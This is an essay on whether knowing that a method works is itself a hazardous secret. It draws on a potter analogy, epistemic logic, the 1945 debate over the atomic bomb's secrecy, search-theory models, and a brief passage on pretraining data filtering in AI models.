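# The knowledge that something works as hazardous information

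## What it means to know that something works

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information. The obvious examples are detailed secrets, such as the blueprint of a weapon, but it can also be hazardous to reveal only that something can be done, or that a certain approach succeeds or fails. The atomic bomb is the standard case. In 1945, several scientists and strategists said that the bomb's main secret was that it worked, and that Hiroshima had given this secret away.

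The question has returned with artificial intelligence. Some developers remove dangerous text from their models' training data. A filter for mechanisms and quantities may let through a plain statement that something worked.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Suppose a potter has tried for years to make a glaze that survives great heat, and half suspects that no such glaze exists. Then a merchant tells her that a rival has one, but the merchant doesn't know what is in it. The potter now has existence knowledge, which means she knows that some way of making such a glaze works without knowing which way.

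The merchant might have brought other news. If he had reported that the rival makes the glaze from crushed shell, the potter would have approach knowledge, which means knowing that a named general approach works without knowing the details needed to carry it out. If he had reported that the rival spent two years on wood ash and cracked every pot, she would have dead-end knowledge, which means knowing that a particular approach failed when someone tried it. A page from the rival's notebook with the materials, proportions and firing would give her recipe knowledge. She might still lack tacit knowledge, which is skill that comes with practice and is hard to write down. For example, the rival may judge the kiln by the colour of the flame. The potter is a searcher, the general term for any person, state, company or AI system trying to find a working method.

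For example, suppose the potter has three materials in mind (ash, shell and river clay) and four ways of firing each, which makes twelve methods, and that at most one of them works. She then faces thirteen possibilities, one for each method and one in which none works.

| What she learns | Kind of knowledge | Possibilities left |
|---|---|---|
| One of the methods works | Existence | 12 |
| A shell glaze works | Approach | 4 |
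| Ash fails, however she fires it | Dead-end | 9, including "none works" |
| Shell with the third firing works | Recipe | 1 |

By this count, existence knowledge rules out the least, only one possibility of thirteen. But the count ignores how likely the potter thought each possibility was. She thought it about as likely as not that no glaze would work, and the merchant's news ruled that out. The news still leaves open a possibility missing from the table, since the rival may have used a material that is not on her list.

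### Knowing that there is a way, and knowing a way

From the merchant's news, the potter learns only that something works, whereas from the notebook she learns of a particular thing that it works. Philosophers call the first kind of knowledge *de dicto* (knowing that a statement is true) and the second *de re* (knowing something about a particular thing). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* introduces the terms with an example from W. V. Quine. Ralph may believe that there are spies, or he may believe that a particular person is a spy, and only the second belief would give the FBI a reason to talk to him.

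Logicians who study "knowing how" use the same distinction. *Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari, Herzig and colleagues, 2017) writes the first form as K∃xφ(x) and the second as ∃xKφ(x), where φ(x) means that x is a way to reach the goal, ∃x means "there is some x", and K means "the agent knows that". The second form implies the first, but the first does not imply the second.

K has its usual meaning here, which Wang (2016), in *Beyond knowing that*, takes from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. An agent knows a statement when she has ruled out every possible situation in which it is false. After the merchant's visit, twelve situations remain open to the potter. A different method works in each of them, so K∃xφ(x) is true, but no single method works in all twelve, so ∃xKφ(x) is false. *Inquisitive Logic as an Epistemic Logic of Knowing How* (2022) draws the same contrast between there being a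 solution for each open situation and there being one solution for all of them.

Approach knowledge is de re about the approach and de dicto about the details. The potter knows that some version of a particular approach, shell, works. In symbols, this is ∃aK∃x(x is a version of a, and φ(x)).

Fervari and colleagues illustrate the gap with a doctor who wants to cure a patient's pain but does not know whether the patient has a certain allergy. If the patient does not have it, pills will cure the pain and surgery is not an option. If the patient has it, the pills may do nothing, but surgery will certainly work. A doctor who can test for the allergy knows how to cure the pain, because the result shows which treatment to choose. Without the test, the doctor still knows that a cure exists in either case but has no plan that is sure to succeed.

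The potter can test methods in her kiln, and this changes her position more than the table suggests. On Fervari and colleagues' definition, an agent knows how to reach a goal if she has a strategy that she knows will succeed after finitely many steps. Once the potter knows that one of the twelve methods works, she has such a strategy, which is to try them one after another until a pot survives. Before the merchant came, she could have fired the same twelve pots, but all of them might have cracked. Existence knowledge guarantees that her search will succeed, provided that the answer is on her list and she can test everything on it.

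The definition treats a search that takes twelve firings the same as one that takes twelve million, although real searchers have limited clay and money. *A Logic of Knowing How* (2015) acknowledges a related oddity in its system, where any agent whose abilities allow a good plan automatically counts as knowing how.

The logic also helps explain why existence knowledge is so hard to keep secret. Wang points out that a person can know that somebody else knows a password without knowing it herself. But anyone who knows that her neighbour knows that it is raining also knows that it is raining. When the potter learns that her rival knows a working glaze, she does not learn the glaze, but she can conclude that one exists, because nobody can know that a method works unless it does. So the rival cannot let people know that he has the secret without giving away part of it.

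The potter knows that "my rival's glaze" works, and that phrase picks out a particular glaze, but this arguably doesn't give her de re knowledge. In Wang's account, Hintikka required that someone who knows who committed a murder have a true sentence naming the murderer and also know who the named person is. "My rival's glaze" is a poor answer to "Which glaze?", just as "The first speaker" is a poor answer to "Who gave the first speech?" Wang notes that one can dispute whether the condition applies in every context. For a searcher, the sensible standard is whether she can act on the description. The philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, whom Wang also discusses, similarly require that a person who knows how to do a thing grasp the method in a "practical mode of presentation", which can include the tacit knowledge that a notebook omits.

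### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom focuses on the harm information can do, and classifies it partly by the form in which it is communicated. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to a potent idea or fact that is already public. Bostrom includes attention hazards because an adversary has to search a vast number of possible ways of doing harm, and anyone who singles out the best ones shortens that search. Clumsy secrecy can have the same effect, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable.

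In June 1939, long before this worry had a name, the physicist Rudolf Peierls hesitated to publish a theoretical paper he had written on nuclear chain reactions. He later said that the mathematics was not very deep, but that he did not want to draw unnecessary attention to something so delicate. He published the paper once he had convinced himself that the danger was remote.

Recipe knowledge clearly belongs with data hazards. Bostrom classes the demonstration that a nuclear bomb is possible as an idea hazard, right after the idea of using fission to make one. He writes that the idea may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and that sometimes the "mere demonstration" of success makes it more likely that someone will manage to repeat it. His three definitions do not mention dead-end knowledge. He also does not try to establish how common or serious any of these hazards is,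 so his classification is not evidence that a demonstration ever helped anybody.

In a later scheme for biological risks, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish separate conceptual ideas from implementation details, and malicious recipients from careless ones. They say that missing details have historically held back weapons programmes, especially terrorist and poorly funded ones. If so, an idea alone does little to help such programmes. But their main categories, like Bostrom's, do not include a separate one for the knowledge that an idea has worked.

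### An idea that everyone had and nobody had tested

That omission matters because people can share an idea for years without knowing whether it works. Fission bombs are a clear example. In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) traced the reaction to the discovery, at the end of 1938, that uranium atoms can split. On 11 February 1939 the American periodical Science News Letter connected fission with explosives, apparently for the first time in print. In May the New York Times reporter William L. Laurence described how a small amount of uranium might wipe out New York City. In June a scientist in Berlin published a review that predicted a violent explosion. Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person in 1939 could have known that such weapons were conceivable.

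It was unclear whether anyone could build an atomic bomb. The physicist Niels Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that April that it would take "the entire efforts of a country". Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, thought nobody could do it. Richard Fowler, a physicist at the University of Michigan, later refused on an official wartime form to work on weapons of mass destruction, and remarked that he "did not know at that time that they were possible". According to Badash and colleagues, the physicists who took up the problem often expected the work to fail, and felt they had to prove this for themselves.

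In September 1939, the principle of the atomic bomb was public, but physicists disagreed about whether a bomb would work. C. P. Snow, the novelist and scientist who edited the British magazine Discovery, explained the principle in an editorial that month and called it fairly simple, but warned that "it may not come off". The Manawatu Times in New Zealand reprinted the editorial as *Atomic Possibilities Were Not So Very Secret* (1945) a week after Hiroshima. The most eminent physicist Snow had consulted thought success improbable, while others considered it as good as done. Sceptics asked why uranium mines had never exploded. Another writer in the same magazine did not expect practical atomic power until "the next century or so".

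These readers had the idea and even the approach, but did not know that it worked. In the potter's terms, they had written down a promising shell mixture but never fired it. Fervari and colleagues make the same point formally, arguing that having a plan that happens to work is not enough for knowing how, since the agent must also know that it will work. Laurence, who had written confidently in 1939, later visited the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos as a reporter. In *The hell bomb* he recalls his shock that scientists there were already sketching a still larger weapon before anybody knew that the first would work. The first test, in July 1945, showed that it did.

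A person may also hear that something works without coming to know it. In January 1939 Luis Alvarez, a physicist at Berkeley, told his colleague Robert Oppenheimer the news that uranium atoms split. Oppenheimer promptly gave a supposed proof that this was impossible. He accepted it only when he saw the signals on an oscilloscope a few hours later, and within minutes he was working out the consequences. Likewise, the potter gains existence knowledge from the merchant only if she has good reason to believe him.

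### Pretraining and the filtering of its data

A language model gets most of its knowledge of the world during pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this stage from later "post-training", which refines a model for particular tasks. A pretraining filter is a rule or classifier that removes text from the collection before pretraining begins. Developers use these filters because knowledge a model never acquired is harder to bring out than knowledge that later training has only hidden. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, note that a few hundred steps of further training can undo most safeguards added after pretraining. Their own models, trained from scratch on data without texts on certain hazardous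 topics in biology, resisted up to 10,000 steps of training designed to restore the missing knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which undoing a filter took orders of magnitude more computing than undoing later safeguards. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also actively suppressed knowledge during pretraining, using medicine as their test subject. Restoring that knowledge took over 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone. This durability matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

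## The 1945 argument that the bomb's main secret was that it worked

The claim that the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed the bomb's main secret developed while the US government was deciding how much to tell the public about the weapon.

### What the Smyth Report told and left out

On 12 August 1945, three days after the second atomic bomb fell on Nagasaki, the US War Department released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an official account of how Americans had built the weapon. It is usually called the Smyth Report after its author, Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that made the bomb. Smyth (1945) explained in the preface that citizens could choose policies wisely only if they had the facts. He wrote for engineers and scientists, who could explain the bomb to everyone else.

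General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted the report for nearly the opposite reason. About half a million people had worked on the bomb, and Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, describes Groves's fear that they would gradually leak its secrets without a clear limit on what they could say. The report set that limit, and Groves told readers in his foreword that it held all the scientific information the government could release and that anyone who disclosed more risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth found it interesting that both those who wanted to reveal as much as possible and those who wanted to reveal as little as possible had supported publication. President Truman gave the final approval.

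Even the title was sensitive. Smyth meant to call the report "Atomic Bombs", but before Hiroshima anyone who saw those words on the cover would have learned what the project was for. The first copies therefore carried only a long, dull subtitle, and officials planned to stamp the title on at the last moment but forgot in the rush.

In the spring of 1945, before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb, Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to Groves, drew up rules for what the report could include. One rule, listed in Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, allowed information that competent scientists generally knew already or could deduce from what they knew "combined with the knowledge that the project was in the overall successful". Smyth and Tolman assumed that the world would soon learn of the success, and asked what else a good scientist could then work out. Quist counts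 the bombing of Hiroshima, which preceded the report, as the first declassification of atomic information.

The Smyth Report includes the basic nuclear physics but leaves out a great deal. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) shows from Smyth's letters that Groves wanted the weapon design work, the metallurgy, and much of the chemistry removed. The chapter on the Los Alamos laboratory hardly goes beyond April 1943. Hanford, the plutonium production site, used a fifth of the project's resources but gets two paragraphs.

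Historians and physicists still disagree about what this selection was for. Graham (2025), in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, calls the report an intelligence operation meant to make it harder for other countries to build a bomb. The physicist Frank von Hippel replied in a letter that the report was accurate and simply showed what was secret and what was not. Wellerstein's account fits von Hippel's reading better, since he attributes the emphasis on physics to the release rules and to the physicists' natural interest in their own field. Whatever the intention, a reader could easily conclude that building the bomb was mostly a physics problem, and so underestimate how much work remained for a country that knew a bomb was possible.

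### The open questions of 1940

To judge what Hiroshima revealed, it helps to know what scientists had been unsure about. By 1940, according to Smyth, they knew that neutrons split uranium atoms, that the splitting releases more neutrons, and that a chain reaction might therefore occur with explosive force. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* he lists the three most pressing questions of that summer:

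1. Could a chain reaction happen under any circumstances?
2. Could anyone separate the rare, more easily split kind of uranium on a large scale?
3. Could the project obtain its other materials in sufficient purity and quantity?

All of these are questions of possibility, but only the one about the chain reaction was about whether nature allowed it at all. The answer depended on the multiplication factor k, the ratio of new neutrons to those there before. The reaction keeps itself going if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. The experiments of spring 1940 were inconclusive. George Pegram, who led the work at Columbia University, wrote that they had not definitely proved that a chain reaction was possible, but were still further from disproving it. In the autumn of 1941 the physicist Enrico Fermi reported a value of about 0.87. Everyone agreed that purer materials and a better arrangement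 would raise it, but nobody could be certain it would pass 1.

The other two questions were about industry. Physicists had already separated tiny amounts of uranium in the laboratory, and Smyth recalled in 1962 that they understood the principles of every separation process the project later used. They did not know whether a factory could separate uranium at a scale and price that a country at war could manage.

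The news from Hiroshima showed every country that a bomb was physically possible, since a chain reaction that is possible in Chicago is possible everywhere. It left partly open whether each country could build the factories, because a poorer country might not be able to do what the United States had done.

Outsiders also couldn't tell from the explosion which of the three questions had turned out well, because there was more than one route to a bomb. They learned which routes had worked from the report. Hiroshima did show that all this knowledge could be combined into a bomb of practical military value, which Smyth later called "the great disclosure".

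### How its holders put the argument

Thorfin Hogness, who had directed the chemistry division of the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, made this argument in the University of Chicago Magazine in the autumn of 1945. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he wrote, "the great secret was out. The bomb works." Every power on earth now knew that it "can be done and must be done". He argued that building a bomb was not too difficult, even for a country starting from scratch, and that the Smyth Report outlined how to do it.

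Time's *International Heads Up* (1945) quoted a similar statement by a group called the Atomic Scientists of Chicago. The group described the fact that the bomb was possible as "the greatest secret", but in the next sentence it accused the Smyth Report of revealing "the most essential secret" by describing the path that development had to follow. The statement therefore ranked both existence knowledge and approach knowledge first. The group expected other countries to need two to five years, compared with the three the Americans had needed to get from the laboratory to the battlefield.

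Leo Szilard, who had worked with Fermi on the chain reaction, was another critic of the report. According to Wellerstein, Szilard had formed his objections by August 1945 and made them public in September, mainly to criticise General Groves. The charge was awkward for Groves because he wanted the scientists to keep quiet but had himself backed the report's publication.

Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale, edited The Absolute Weapon (1946), which South Asian Voices' *Quote of the Week Brodie and the Absolute Weapon* places among the earliest thinking on nuclear deterrence. In a preliminary draft of his own contribution, Brodie started from the common military view that the only real way to keep a device secret is to hide its existence. By that standard, the bomb lost the basis of its secrecy on 6 August 1945.

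The physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe went further in One World or None, an essay collection published the same year. As Time's *World War III Preview* (1946) summarised their chapter, almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years without stealing any secrets, because there was no essential secret to steal.

The best-known version comes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), he compares scientists with codebreakers. The most important thing a codebreaker can know about a message is that it is not gibberish, so a common trick is to mix meaningless strings of letters with real messages. Wiener thought that the most important thing to know about atomic explosives was, similarly,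 that they were possible. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer changes his whole attitude, he wrote, and is "already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". Wiener gives no calculation for this figure and does not say whether it measures time, cost or uncertainty.

Many of these writers had a political reason to make the argument. Hogness was attacking a bill in Congress that would have allowed up to ten years in prison for wilful or grossly negligent breaches of atomic security rules, and he wanted the government to release its basic science. Strict secrecy about the rest was harder to justify if the main secret was already out. Smyth had his own report to defend, and it could have done little harm if Hiroshima had already revealed what mattered. These motives don't make the argument wrong, but they mean the men were not neutral judges of how much the secret was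 worth.

### The premises and the objections to them

None of these writers set the argument out step by step. Put together, their versions rest on four premises:

1. Capable people outside the project doubted that anyone could build a bomb.
2. This doubt held back their efforts more than missing details did.
3. Once the doubt was gone, governments would pay for the work.
4. With enough money and talent, a country could find out the rest in a few years.

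Many capable outsiders doubted that an atomic bomb was possible, as the public disagreements of 1939 show, and the German physicists whom Britain held at Farm Hall in 1945 were sceptical when they first heard of Hiroshima. But by 1941 James Chadwick and other British physicists were convinced that a chain reaction in the rare kind of uranium was achievable, and the Soviet Union had started work on a bomb before Hiroshima. Some of the most important groups seeking a bomb may therefore have had the least need to learn that one worked.

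Hogness thought doubt had held back the German effort. He wrote that it might have been a hundred times greater if the German government had had faith in its scientists and the Germans had feared that their enemy might finish a bomb before the war ended. This is a guess about something that never happened, and by his account the Germans lacked a motive as well as confidence.

The American project offers better evidence, because Smyth recorded what had changed by the time its leaders decided to expand it. At the end of 1941 the project had not achieved a chain reaction, and it had no appreciable amount of separated uranium and only minute amounts of plutonium. Smyth judged that tangible progress since 1940 was "not great", and that a psychological change had perhaps mattered more. Fermi and Szilard were possibly no surer than before that a bomb could be built, but many other people had grown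 used to the idea. Pegram and his colleague Harold Urey visited Britain that autumn and brought home a sense of urgency. Smyth wrote that the exchanges with the British that year mattered less for accurate data than for general impressions. In November a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that a bomb of enormous power was about as certain as any untested prediction could be. The United States was also close to war, and huge spending now looked like a necessary precaution.

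This history supports part of the premise, since confidence did more than new detail to secure the funding. Doubt could also delay a good idea. When Smyth suggested to the project's committee one way of separating uranium, he heard that others had investigated it and considered it impossible. He discussed it again with the physicist Ernest Lawrence after they happened to meet in October 1941, and by December Lawrence was separating tiny amounts.

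But the same history weakens the conclusion people drew from the premise. The Americans launched a project that cost two billion dollars before experiments had shown that a chain reaction could sustain itself. Theory, fear and the opinion of colleagues they trusted persuaded them without a demonstration. If another government could become confident in the same way, keeping the bomb's success secret would not have stopped it.

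Hogness's phrase "can be done and must be done" combines existence knowledge, that a bomb can be built, with the judgment that a country must build one, which depends on who else has it, how much damage it does and what its owner might do next. Governments learned all of this at once from Hiroshima, so a rush of spending afterwards would not show how much of it came from existence knowledge alone. Similarly, in the earlier potter example, the merchant's news would affect her differently if the rival used his glaze to take all her customers.

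Fear of a rival can also push a country to pursue an advance before anyone has proved that it works. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, a guide to deciding what the US government should classify, quotes the physicist L. W. Nordheim, who wrote in 1954 that a country will have the incentive to pursue an advance if it knows that the other side has achieved it or is working on it. Groves, who later played down what Hiroshima had given away, seems to have understood this during the war, when he spent years hiding the project's existence. Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025) reproduces a rule from his memoirs that nobody should publish anything that might draw attention to any phase of the project. Wellerstein describes how Groves censored newspapers that even mentioned large secret factories, so that rival scientists would not speed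 up their own work.

In the longer run, the premise holds only for some countries. Most industrial nations have known since 1945 that a bomb is possible, but most have never built one. Many had the means, but the cost, their alliances or their politics stopped them.

The scientists and Groves disagreed most openly about whether a country that knew the bomb worked could find out the rest in a few years. At a public meeting in Washington in December 1945, Groves said a foreign bomb was a problem for Americans' grandchildren. When someone pointed out that the project's scientists almost unanimously disagreed, he replied that they did not understand the problem. He argued that the obstacles were in engineering rather than science, and that the Soviet Union might have first-rate scientists but lacked America's engineers and industrial laboratories.

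Brodie answered that the Americans had needed two and a half years without knowing that they would succeed. He thought it smug to assume that another great nation would need twenty or thirty years when it knew that the bomb had been built. He added that Americans were often wasteful and had been pursuing many other scientific projects at the same time. A smaller country could put its best people on this one job, as Japan had concentrated on torpedoes before the war and produced a superb one. A naval officer from Los Alamos had tried to show an audience how difficult the work was by describing a problem that was solved only because one scientist misunderstood another. Brodie replied that foreign scientists could misunderstand each other too, so the United States could hardly base its security on such difficulties.

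Brodie's reply makes thirty years look very unlikely, but it doesn't show that knowing the bomb worked would account for the time saved. A country that came second could also read the Smyth Report, hire people with relevant experience and avoid some of the false starts. Some of the scientists also agreed with Groves about the engineering. Hogness wrote that most of the remaining secrets lay in know-how and in a high degree of industrial development. He thought the United States could give another country all its basic science and might not bring that country's first bomb forward by a single day. He and Groves largely agreed on where the difficulty was but disagreed about how long a determined country would take to overcome it, and neither had any way of measuring that in 1945.

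Scientists could recover some of the missing science quickly. Soon after the war, a group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had not worked on the bomb held seminars to understand the physics behind the Smyth Report, and they submitted a book for publication in 1946. According to the son of one member, who wrote in response to Graham's article, security concerns delayed the book until 1948, and the group agreed to drop its discussion of a design idea that was then among the project's most sensitive secrets. The Smyth Report had omitted this idea, yet outsiders were ready to publish it within about a year. The case supports the scientists on the physics, but it does not answer Groves's objection, because writing a textbook chapter is much easier than building a factory.

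The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, within the Chicago group's range of two to five years. But spies had given it the design of the Nagasaki weapon, so the date alone does not show how quickly a country could have built a bomb on its own, knowing only that one had worked.

### Most valuable, easiest to keep, or the only secret that mattered

People who repeat the 1945 argument often combine three claims: that the bomb's most valuable secret was that it was possible, that this was the only secret the United States could have kept, and that no other secret was worth keeping. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

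The claim about value has the widest support. Smyth wrote in 1962 that published information and espionage had probably mattered little to other countries compared with "the knowledge of basic principles, and the certainty that success could be achieved". He also admitted that nobody could really estimate how much each had contributed. His inclusion of basic principles matters because a country that did not know the physics could do little with the news that a bomb worked.

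Frank Spedding, a chemist who had advised Groves on declassification, took the opposite view in 1949, arguing that "the real secret" was the scientific and industrial know-how needed to carry out the work on a large scale. The two views can be reconciled, because which secret is most valuable depends on who is trying to build a bomb and how far they have come. For a government that has not decided whether to begin, knowing that a bomb works can be worth more than any blueprint. Once the government has begun and is confident of success, that knowledge adds almost nothing, but it still lacks the know-how.

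Later American writing on secrecy kept the claim but gave it less prominence. The guide to classification lists ten ways in which a disclosure can help an adversary. One is to show what can be achieved, for example that an atomic bomb will work. The principle behind an achievement, the methods that fail and detailed know-how are listed separately. The guide also quotes two restatements of the 1945 view. In 1981, Alexander DeVolpi and three co-authors wrote: "Remove the uncertainty about whether, and it is much easier to figure out how." In 1982, a panel of the US National Academies wrote that the most important fact about a technology is probably that it exists. These passages show that the idea lasted, but neither adds a measurement to Wiener's figure of fifty per cent.

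Wiener claimed that the only secret the United States might have kept was that the bomb was possible. He thought a law of nature was the last thing anyone should hope to keep secret, because scientists elsewhere can discover it. Once they knew the problem had an answer, they would solve it within a few years anywhere in the world. On this view, the technical secrets were bound to be lost, and only silence about the bomb's success could have delayed the search.

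Hogness records that before Hiroshima some of the project's scientists had proposed that the United States never explode a bomb, even as an experiment. Nobody would then know whether it worked, and other countries might assume the project had failed and decide not to try. Opponents replied that the secret would get out anyway, that the government had to account for two billion dollars, and that in a democracy it could not get money for further work without public support. They also feared that many Americans might die if the bomb was held back. Hogness thought the plan impractical.

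The opponents had good reasons. Half a million people had worked on the project, and sudden government silence about its largest secret would have raised questions. The milder proposals that Hogness describes, such as exploding a bomb in front of Japanese officials or on an isolated target, would have spared lives but revealed the secret just as surely as Hiroshima did. In June 1945, a group of scientists in Chicago had already warned the government in the Franck Report that the bomb could not remain a secret American weapon for more than a few years. In the extract published in La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan*, they predict that an arms race will follow the "first revelation of our possession" unless the world agrees on effective controls. Like Wiener, they treated the revelation as the start of the race, but they did not expect secrecy to delay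 it for long.

Wiener's claim also fails because the United States did keep other secrets for a time. The Smyth Report left out most of the chemistry and engineering. Decades later, the government still classified some details of how to enrich uranium, including details that its main adversaries probably already had, to hinder countries that had not yet built a bomb.

That policy would make no sense if nothing else were worth keeping secret. Seitz and Bethe, as Time reported them, came close to saying that nothing else was, but Hogness did not. He accepted that the government might reasonably withhold technical information of purely military value, such as the bomb's detonating mechanism. Smyth wrote that the secrets missing from his report were "of enormous value to men trying to build atomic weapons". The 1945 release rules favoured releasing anything that a group of fifteen scientists,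 at most five of them senior, could discover in a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. The guide to classification concludes from this that a fact is not worth hiding if an adversary can find it with less than fifteen scientist-years of work. By the same reasoning, a fact that would take much more work to find may well be worth hiding.

The value of such secrets depends on what a delay can achieve. In November 1945 a committee of project scientists under Tolman told Groves that concealing science could not protect the country in the long run. It conceded that there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that the same control would weaken the country disastrously in perhaps twenty. In 1962 Smyth thought it no longer mattered much whether secrecy might have delayed other countries by a few months or even a year or two. He may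 be right about a rival as large and determined as the Soviet Union, but elsewhere a delay could change the outcome. Leaders in Brazil and South Africa had known since 1945 that the bomb worked, but the guide to classification reports a view that secrecy and other controls slowed both countries' uranium programmes long enough for opponents of nuclear weapons to gain political control and end the programmes.

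## What a searcher gains from learning that a solution exists

Wiener wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is about halfway to finding it. We can test this with a small model.

### Ten approaches and one prize

Suppose the potter from the earlier example now wants a red glaze that never fades. She can think of ten equally promising approaches. Trying one costs a gold coin and shows for certain whether it works. At most one works, and she puts the chance that one does at 0.2, so each has a 0.02 chance of working. A working glaze would earn her 12 coins.

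If no approach works, she will spend 10 coins finding that out. If one works, she will need 5.5 tries on average, because the right approach is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between. Her expected spending is therefore:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 9.1 coins

Her expected winnings are only 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 coins. Trying just a few approaches would not help, because the first try costs 1 coin and brings in 0.24 coins on average. Each failure makes the remaining approaches slightly more likely to work, but even the tenth try would bring in only about 0.29 coins on average, so she never starts.

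Then a merchant tells her that a rival sells such a glaze, and she is sure that the rival used one of her ten approaches. The chance that any given approach works rises from 0.02 to 0.1. She now expects to spend 5.5 coins to win 12, so she starts searching.

The news makes the search worth 6.5 coins to her by removing the risk that she spends ten coins and finds nothing. It doesn't shorten a successful search, which would take 5.5 tries on average even without the news.

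Whether the news changes her decision depends on the size of the prize. Once she knows that a solution exists, the search is worthwhile for any prize above 5.5 coins, instead of only for prizes above 45.5 coins. A searcher who expects to win 50 coins will start either way. A large enough prize justifies a search that is unlikely to succeed, which may be why the American government paid for a bomb project before anyone had achieved a chain reaction.

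### The news measured in bits

Information theory measures a piece of news by how unlikely it was beforehand. Learning that something with probability p is true supplies log₂(1/p) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss supplies one bit. The merchant's news had a probability of 0.2, so it supplies log₂(1/0.2), or about 2.3 bits. Identifying the working approach takes log₂(1/0.02), or about 5.6 bits, because each approach began with a 0.02 chance of working. Knowing that a solution exists therefore supplies 41 per cent of the information the potter needs. The potter needs the other 3.3 bits to pick one approach out of ten.

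For N equally likely approaches and a prior chance p that one of them works, the share is:

log₂(1/p) ÷ (log₂(1/p) + log₂N)

This equals one half exactly when p = 1/N, which with ten approaches means a prior chance of 0.1. Wiener's figure is therefore right when the searcher is as uncertain about whether an answer exists as about which answer it is.

| Prior chance that one of the ten works | Bits from the news | Bits needed to name the answer | Share | Starts without the news? |
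|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 67% | No |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 50% | No |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 41% | No |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 23% | No |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 4% | Yes |

The share shrinks as the searcher's prior confidence rises and as the list of approaches grows. With a thousand approaches and a prior chance of 0.2, learning that a solution exists supplies only 19 per cent. A searcher with a thousand approaches would reach Wiener's fifty per cent only if she had thought the chance of success was one in a thousand. A searcher who had thought the odds were even would reach it only if she had two approaches.

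Bits measure uncertainty, not work. When the potter's prior chance is 0.5, the news supplies less than a quarter of the information, yet it turns an expected loss of 1.75 coins into an expected gain of 6.5. When her prior chance is 0.2, the news supplies 41 per cent of the information, but she has still made none of her tries. If Wiener meant that half the scientist's work was already done, the model does not support him.

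### Pandora's boxes

Economists have studied searches like this since Martin Weitzman solved a general version. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979), Pandora faces several closed boxes. Each holds an unknown reward and costs something to open, and she may keep only the best reward she finds. Weitzman's applications include a research department choosing among uncertain technologies for the same purpose.

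His solution gives each box a reservation price, the sure reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box. She should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop when she holds a reward higher than the reservation price of every closed box. If every box offers the same prize R, costs c to open and succeeds with probability q, its reservation price is R − c/q, as long as the expected prize, qR, is greater than c.

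After the merchant's visit, each of the potter's approaches has a reservation price of 12 − 1/0.1 = 2 coins. This is more than the zero she gets by giving up, so she should try one. Before the visit, a try lost 0.76 coins on average, so she was right not to try any.

Weitzman's rule also shows a limit to what a searcher gains from knowing that a solution exists. When all the boxes offer the same prize, the searcher should next open the one with the highest chance of success per coin. The merchant's news multiplies every chance by five, so the order stays the same. The potter would need a hint about the method to know where to begin.

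A searcher should sometimes try a long shot first, even without confidence that it will work. In Weitzman's opening example, a department can develop either of two processes. Alpha will save either 100 or 55, while omega has a 0.2 chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. The department should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and better on average, because a success would end the search and a failure would still leave alpha to try. The expected values are close, at 56.3 for starting with omega and 55.9 for starting with alpha.

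Weitzman assumed that the boxes are independent, but the potter's approaches are not, since at most one can work. He warned that the best strategy could become very complicated if Pandora also learned about the other boxes by opening one. *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2021) explains that the best box to open next may then depend on everything found so far. However, Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, found that simple reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of ways in which a searcher might learn. Gergatsouli and Tzamos (2023), in *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations*, proved that Weitzman's rule is approximately optimal when the boxes are correlated. The potter's problem is simpler because her approaches are all alike. A failure improves the odds of the others equally, so the order doesn't matter and she only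 has to decide whether to search.

### Starting, persisting and narrowing the list

In the ten-approach model, the news affects only the decision to start. A potter who had good reason to start would never stop halfway, because each failure makes the next try slightly more likely to succeed.

Chess players face a small version of this decision at every move, when they choose whether to look for something special. Play Magnus, a chess site, describes a game in which Magnus Carlsen and Viswanathan Anand both missed a strong knight move, and argues that either would have found it instantly if shown the position and asked for the best move. *Can You Spot The Tactics That Puzzle World Champion Ray Robson Missed?* collects similar lapses by a champion solver of chess puzzles. These are anecdotes, and someone given a puzzle knows when to look, as well as that there is something to find. But these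 lapses show how an expert can have all the skill needed for a solution and still miss it because nothing prompted a search.

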